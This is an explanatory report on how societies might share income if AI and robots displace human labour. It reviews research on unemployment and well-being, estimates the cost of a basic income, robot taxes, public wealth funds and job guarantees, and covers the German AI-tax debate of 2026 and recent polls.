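Large prizes left Swedish lottery winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but most of them kept working. People who lose a job lose more than their pay. In 1930 the factory that employed most of Marienthal, an Austrian village, shut down. The social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, even though they had more free time and the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people daily structure, contact with others, shared goals, status and regular activity. The villagers were also very poor, so the Marienthal study alone can't separate the effects of losing these things from the effects of losing wages.

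Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed Germans who became unemployed and found in 1998 that their satisfaction with life fell far more than the lost income could explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much happier with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. In an earlier German study, Knabe, Schöb and their colleagues found that unemployed people enjoyed an average day about as much as employed people did, despite being less satisfied with their lives overall.

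Retirement has little average effect on life satisfaction, but people who are forced to retire become less satisfied. A 25-year-old whom no firm needs would not have a pensioner's status as someone who has finished working.

In the most direct test, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some refugees in camps in Bangladesh paid work, others the same amount of money without work, and a third group almost nothing. Work improved people's mental well-being far more than money alone, and two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The refugees had little else to do, so the effect might be smaller where people have clubs, hobbies and money to travel.

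Unemployment could also hurt less if it were normal. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where more of those around them were also out of work. People may also need only a little work to protect their mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that British people who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who took full-time jobs, though people who choose such short hours may differ from those who don't. If the finding holds, a country could share a small amount of human work among many people and keep most of the psychological benefit, but those people would need another source of income.

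## Proposals for sharing the income, and what they would cost

The most direct way to give people an income that doesn't depend on a job is to send everyone the same amount of money. Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur, ran for president in 2020 promising every adult $1,000 a month, and American arguments about universal basic income still tend to use that sum. Paying it to the country's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is about 10 per cent of national output, roughly $32 trillion, and three fifths of federal tax revenue.

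### What people would pay back

If the government paid for the UBI with an additional flat tax on the roughly $17 trillion of income that Americans report on their tax returns, the rate would have to be 19 per cent. The table divides adults into five equal groups, with rounded incomes that add up to about that total.

| Group | Income per adult | Additional tax | Change after the $12,000 payment |
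|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $5,000 | $1,000 | +$11,000 |
| Second fifth | $25,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| Middle fifth | $45,000 | $8,600 | +$3,400 |
| Fourth fifth | $75,000 | $14,300 | −$2,300 |
| Richest fifth | $165,000 | $31,400 | −$19,400 |

An adult on $63,000 would pay as much in tax as she received. The poorest three groups would gain about $1.2 trillion and the richest two would lose the same amount, a transfer of 3.7 per cent of national output. The government would pay out the other $2 trillion and collect it back in tax from the same people. A negative income tax could leave everyone with the same income as the UBI without paying out and collecting back that money. The adult on $25,000, for example, would get a single cheque for $7,200.

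The higher tax rate is a drawback either way, since someone who now loses 30 cents of each additional dollar she earns would lose 49. If people earned a twentieth less as a result, the added tax would have to rise from 19 to 20 per cent, and if they earned a fifth less, to 24 per cent. Widerquist calculated in 2017 that a UBI at the poverty line would have a net cost of only about 3 per cent of GDP, but his plan would tax the earnings of people who gained from it at 50 per cent.

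Some supporters would pay for a UBI by abolishing existing benefits. In 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculated that replacing most working-age benefits with equal payments of the same total cost would increase poverty in Finland, France and Britain, because the existing benefits go mainly to people who need them. In the United States, a UBI of $1,000 a month would be only about half the average state pension. Most supporters say a UBI should be paid on top of pensions and disability benefits, but then it would cost the full amount in the table.

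Others want AI companies to pay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that governments could finance a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). The companies are still too small to fund one. If the government took all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, about $100 billion a year in July 2026, each American adult would receive about $370 a year.

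### The same payment in an economy full of robots

In the economy of ten people and 100 robots, where each produces one unit a year, a 10 per cent levy on income from the robots raises 10 units, or one for each person. Someone with only a wage goes from 1 unit to 2. The owner of 70 robots pays 7 units and gets 1 back, so her income falls from 71 to 65. With 1,000 robots, the same levy would give each person 10 units.

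The levy on 100 robots takes 9 per cent of output, slightly less than the American UBI would. But it pays everyone a full wage, while $12,000 is only about a fifth of a typical full-time American wage. If everyone works, the size of the payment relative to the average wage is

payment ÷ wage = levy rate × (1 − labour share) ÷ labour share

| Labour share | Payment from a 10% levy on capital income, relative to the average wage |
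|---|---|
| 60% (the United States today) | 7% |
| 45% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 9% (ten people and 100 robots) | 100% |

The levy also does less harm in the robot economy than it would today, because having fewer robots would not lower wages there.

The difficult period comes between these two states, when wages may already have fallen but there are not yet many machines to tax. Korinek and Suh's simulated economy starts with machinery equivalent to 4.6 workers for each human worker. If machines could suddenly do every task, the wage would drop by almost two thirds, and the government would need to tax all machine income at about 39 per cent to make up the loss. The stock of machines doubles roughly every four years, so the necessary tax rate would fall to 20 per cent after four years and 10 per cent after eight.

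But the levy would delay that relief. Under the model's growth formula, a lasting 39 per cent levy, with no allowance for wear, would cut the growth of the machine stock from 18 per cent a year to about 8, so the stock would take more than eight years to double.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model where a tax on workers made more productive by AI protects the wages of workers it replaces. As AI improves, the necessary tax rate rises to a peak and then falls. Mediocre AI can lower a worker's pay without making anyone else much richer, so there is little to share. Governments would also have to pass the heaviest taxes early, when owners have gained least and voters may still doubt that the change is permanent.

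### Musk's universal high income

In 2016 Musk thought there was a good chance of a universal basic income, and in 2023 he began predicting a universal high income instead. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* that on a podcast in December 2026 Musk renamed it "universal epic income" and said it would arrive in five to ten years, in a world where anyone could go to the Moon or Mars.

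Musk explained most clearly how people would get the money in April 2026, when he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" in a post quoted by Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*. According to Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, he argued that AI and robots would raise production so much that prices would tend to fall, so the government could hand out money safely. He repeated the prediction at the White House in September, and according to Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, he also expected demand for human labour to stay strong during the transition. In December he told Tesla's shareholders that people would be able to have almost anything they wanted. He has not said how large the cheques would be or which taxes, if any, would pay for them.

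If a high income means $100,000 a year, paying it to every American adult would cost $27 trillion, or 84 per cent of the country's present output. If output were ten times as large, the same payments would cost about 8 per cent of it. Output would take about 14 years to grow tenfold at 18 per cent a year, the rate in the Korinek-Suh model, and more than a century at 2 per cent.

The argument about prices is partly right. If an economy produces twice as much and people spend the same number of dollars, prices halve, so the government can create some money without causing inflation. Americans hold about 70 cents in cash and bank deposits for each dollar of yearly output. If they kept doing so, an economy growing at 18 per cent a year could absorb new money worth about 13 per cent of its output each year, compared with only 1.4 per cent at 2 per cent growth. Banks now create most new money when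 they lend, and the government would have to take over that role to collect the full amount. Printing money could pay for a large income only after growth had become extremely fast. Before then, printing enough to pay for one would raise prices.

The podcast's host, Tim Pool, asked Musk where the average person would get the money to buy from him. Musk replied that people could rent robots and would need no capital as long as the robots earned more than the rent. His examples were a driver who runs 20 self-driving cars and a contractor who manages 20 robots, both earning 20 times as much as before. That would work for the first few drivers, but if all of them did it, there would be 20 times as many cars, and fares would fall until each car earned little more than its rent. The drivers would then earn what their own time was worth, and the owners of the cars would collect the rent.

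### Public funds that own the robots

James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed in *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976) that the public should own part of the machinery. A National Mutual Fund would borrow from the central bank, invest in modern factories and pay the profits to every adult as a dividend. He also wanted the government to make people save part of their income when necessary to keep the additional spending from causing inflation.

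The dividends would be small at first. A fund that borrowed $1 trillion at 4 per cent and earned 7 per cent would make $30 billion a year, or $110 per adult. A fund without debts would need $300,000 per adult to pay each of them $12,000 by spending 4 per cent of its value each year. That comes to $81 trillion, which is probably more than the total value of shares listed on American exchanges. Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per person, but Norway built it over three decades from oil it already controlled.

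Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a faster method in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute both to all adults. Altman estimated that each adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade if companies and land doubled in value. After 20 years, the original shareholders' stake would have shrunk to about 60 per cent of its initial size.

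Altman has since moved further towards ownership. Rajan quotes him as preferring "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" to a basic income. Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview Altman favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing power. People could use their share or sell it for cash, in which case their income from it would rise and fall with the price of computing.

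MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As 'Universal Basic Income'* (2026) reports that "universal basic capital" has begun to attract politicians from both American parties. Congress has already enacted a small version, a 2025 law under which the government puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5 per cent a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

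The strongest objection to buying shares is that the price already includes the profits investors expect, so a public fund would gain only if robots proved more profitable than that. The shares could still be good insurance, since the fund would gain most in the future where wages did worst. But shifting wealth to people who have none requires someone to give up shares without full payment, as under Altman's tax. Existing shareholders, including pension funds, would take much of that loss when the government announced the tax.

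A tax on profits can work much like a public fund that owns shares. A government that collects 21 per cent of a company's profits receives about as much as it would from a 21 per cent stake without votes, as long as the company can't hide its profits. The advantage of a fund is that it can own companies abroad.

### The theory of robot taxes

Economists have traditionally opposed taxes on particular machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should let firms produce in the cheapest way and redistribute by taxing people. A tax on robots makes firms use more expensive methods, which leaves less to share.

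One of those conditions is that the government can tax different kinds of work at different rates. In practice, it can't easily tax a welder and a nurse differently when they earn the same income. A tax on welding robots raises welders' pay and lowers the pay of the engineers who work with the robots. This narrows the gap that income tax has to close, so the government can set lower income tax rates, which discourage work less.

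*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, applies this reasoning to a model in which young people choose between routine jobs, which robots can do, and other jobs, and can't switch later. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until the workers already in routine jobs retire, then end the tax, because younger people chose their occupation knowing about the robots. This result depends on people having other occupations to choose, and they would have few if robots could do nearly any job.

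Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, two economists at MIT, showed how to set such a tax using evidence on wages. With Acemoglu and Restrepo's American estimates, they calculated a tax of between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, because the rate depends on how much each additional robot adds to inequality, and that effect may shrink. A tax this small would raise little money. If the 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 cost $100,000 each, a 3.7 per cent tax would have raised about $140 million, or 50 cents per adult.

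*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That is plausible because the tax would support office workers' pay and make switching less attractive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists other proposals, including taxes on AI chips and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process.

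All such taxes have to define what they tax, which is difficult. Almost any machine tool has some automatic functions, and in a few years most software will probably include an AI model. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt for this reason that governments could administer robot taxes. A simpler reform would be to stop taxing machines more lightly than labour. Acemoglu, Restrepo and their colleague Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that American taxes took more than 25 per cent of the return on labour and about 5 per cent of the return on equipment and software.

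The type of tax also affects whether firms automate too much. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, neither a profit tax nor a UBI changes a firm's decision to automate. In the earlier example, a firm gains 26.5 by replacing a worker with AI. A 30 per cent profit tax leaves it with about 18.5, so it still replaces her. A charge of 31.5 for each job automated, equal to the sales that the other nine firms lose, would turn the gain into a loss of 5, and the firm would keep her. The government would have to know those lost sales to set the right charge, and a charge that was too high would stop useful automation.

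### When wages shrink as a source of tax

Most governments get most of their revenue by taxing wages and what people buy with them. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, argue that consumption taxes could become the main source as AI displaces labour. An owner who uses her income to build more robots pays no consumption tax until she buys things for herself, so the tax does little to discourage investment.

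A tax on spending also redistributes less than the levy on robot income. Suppose the owner of 70 robots in the ten-person economy spends 31 of her 71 units and invests the rest, while the other nine people spend everything. A tax of about 14 per cent on spending would then raise 10 units. The owner would pay 4.4 units, compared with 7 under the levy, and the other nine would each gain about 0.4 units instead of 0.7.

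Korinek and Lockwood think that even this tax could become inadequate if autonomous AI systems came to use a growing share of output themselves, for example to build more computers. Governments would then have to tax the systems directly. They compare setting the tax rate to managing a fishery, where a large catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. The best rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later.

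### Capital flight

Countries that tax capital also compete with one another. The global average corporate tax rate fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinational companies shift more than a third of the profits they make abroad to tax havens. Over 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from much of it.

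Trammell and Patel's argument for a global tax on capital probably holds for software and for factories that can sell from anywhere. But a robot that helps old people in Hamburg out of bed has to be in Hamburg, whoever owns it, and the city can tax it there. Land can't move either, and a data centre needs a site with enough electricity. Governments can also tax goods where people buy them, since few customers would move abroad to avoid a sales tax. The more robots work in homes, shops and hospitals, the easier they would be to tax locally.

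A poor country whose people buy robot services from foreign companies could also use such a tax, but the revenue would be limited by what its people could afford to buy. None of the domestic taxes would move money from countries with many robots to countries with few.

### Paying people to work

A wage subsidy tops up low pay, so an employer can hire someone whose work is worth less than she needs to live on. The economist Edmund Phelps has argued for one since the 1990s, and Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies during an AI slump. The US government already adds to the wages of many low-paid parents through the tax system. A subsidy of $3 an hour for the 60 million lowest-paid workers, at 1,700 hours a year each, would cost about $300 billion a year, or 1 per cent of output.

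The cost of a wage subsidy rises as robots get cheaper. In the warehouse example, a robot could do a picker's job for $60 a day, so a picker who needs $200 a day would need a subsidy of $140. If the robot's cost fell to $30, she would need $170. The subsidy eventually becomes nearly the whole wage, and people who can't work don't receive it. Supporters can reply that a job also gives people structure and status, which cash doesn't provide.

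A job guarantee goes further, with the government employing anyone who wants work at a fixed wage. At $15 an hour, plus a quarter more for materials and management, a full-time job costs about $39,000 a year. Ten million jobs would cost 1.2 per cent of American output. If half the workforce of about 170 million needed such a job, the programme would cost $3.3 trillion, about the same as the UBI before tax.

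Austria tested the idea from 2020 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, by offering a job to everyone there who had been out of work for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, then at Oxford, found that participants became better off, more satisfied and less isolated. Each job cost about €30,000 a year, roughly what the state would have spent on the same person if they had stayed unemployed. The scheme was small, and the rest of the country still needed workers. If robots could do the same tasks better, many of the jobs would become like the unproductive government posts in the Gulf.

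Shorter hours would share the remaining work among more people. If robots cut the labour a firm needs from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200, it can dismiss 20 of its 100 workers or shorten everyone's week from 40 hours to 32. The American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. In this firm, that would leave the wage bill unchanged and give workers the whole gain, so the firm would have no reason to buy the robots. Paying 36 hours' wages for 32 hours' work would split the gain between the workers and the firm, before counting the cost of the robots.

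Past reductions in working hours have created few jobs. The economist Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that when German unions won a shorter week, hourly pay rose but employment didn't. Shorter hours would also do little for people whose hourly wage had collapsed, but would still spread the psychological benefits of having a job.

### Cash without ownership

Some supporters of basic income distrust the technology executives who endorse it. Mureithi warns that a payment could help powerful companies win public acceptance while ownership stays in a few hands. People who live on a payment depend on whoever decides its size, as Alaskans have learned from cuts to their dividend.

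If people own shares directly, a government can take them only by confiscation, which courts can block more easily than a budget cut. A public fund is no safer than a government payment if the same politicians control both. Direct owners who are in debt, however, might sell their shares in the first year, as many Russians did with the privatisation vouchers they received in 1992. A rule against selling would prevent that but put the government back in control.

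State pensions give some reason for optimism that a UBI would last. They give most retired people no ownership of anything, yet governments rarely dare to cut them, because pensioners vote in large numbers and most other people expect to become pensioners. A UBI would have even more recipients to defend it, but their votes would protect it only if elections still mattered to a government that no longer needed its people's work.

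### The German debate of autumn 2026

In Germany, these ideas have reached government quickly but are far from becoming law. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said in March that an unconditional basic income could be part of the response to AI. In October he said he would no longer use the term but still wanted to examine the concept, and proposed taxing the "extremely high" revenue from AI to pay for retraining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He retreated the same day, saying he was not talking about new taxes.

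The dispute continued for weeks and divided his own party, the conservative CDU. Jirmann and Hauser (2026), in *Debatte*, report that the education minister, Karin Prien, supported an AI tax, while the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz opposed it. The Social Democratic finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, wanted to examine the proposals. By late November Wildberger saw the tax only as a long-term option, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

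Merz was more open to basic income than his party's position suggested. When a journalist asked him about it at a government summit in November, he said he saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) interprets this as a hint of sympathy, though he made no commitment.

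The practical problem in the German debate is how to pay for the welfare state. Employers and employees each pay about 21 per cent of gross wages in social contributions, up to a ceiling, but nothing is due on work done by machines. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, proposes a levy on a firm's whole value added, which is its wages plus its profits. A firm that pays €6 million in wages and makes €4 million in profit now owes about €1.26 million in employer contributions. If it automates and its wages fall to €2 million while its profit rises to €8 million, it owes only €0.42 million. A levy of 12.6 per cent on its €10 million of value added would raise €1.26 million in both cases. Cornelißen would charge a higher rate to firms with high profits and few staff, and would base the exemption for small firms on sales, so that a firm couldn't qualify by dismissing staff.

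Such a levy avoids having to define AI, but it also taxes investment. Experts interviewed by ntv warned that an AI tax would hurt medium-sized firms and German competitiveness (Kipper 2026, *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*). Julia Jirmann of the Tax Justice Network in Germany also opposes an AI tax, but she would prefer an excess-profits tax, a tax on billionaires and international rules against profit shifting.

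German officials are preparing for a modest change. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads the federal employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and that a similar number of new ones may appear. The losses would be a little over 0.1 per cent of German jobs a year.

### Programmes and polls elsewhere

The Marshall Islands began paying all its citizens about $200 every three months in late 2025, from a trust fund that the United States helped finance. South Korea is paying residents of several rural counties 150,000 won (about $100) a month in a two-year trial that began in 2026. In 2017 it reduced a tax break for firms that invest in automation, which some newspapers inaccurately called the world's first robot tax.

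Voters have been sceptical of basic income. In 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected one, and in October 2025 Hamburg's voters turned down a trial. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45 per cent of Americans favoured a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and 54 per cent opposed it, though two thirds of adults under 30 were in favour.

Americans are more willing to support measures that respond specifically to AI. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, surveyed 56,000 people about 79 economic policies and published the results in August 2026 as *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. Of the 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents. Help with jobs and training was clearly more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership. Retraining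 would do little in an economy where robots could also do the new jobs, but most respondents were probably not imagining such an economy.

In October 2026 a survey of over 7,300 American adults found that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). The survey's index of attitudes to AI stood at 42 out of 100. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow the development of AI rather than stop it.
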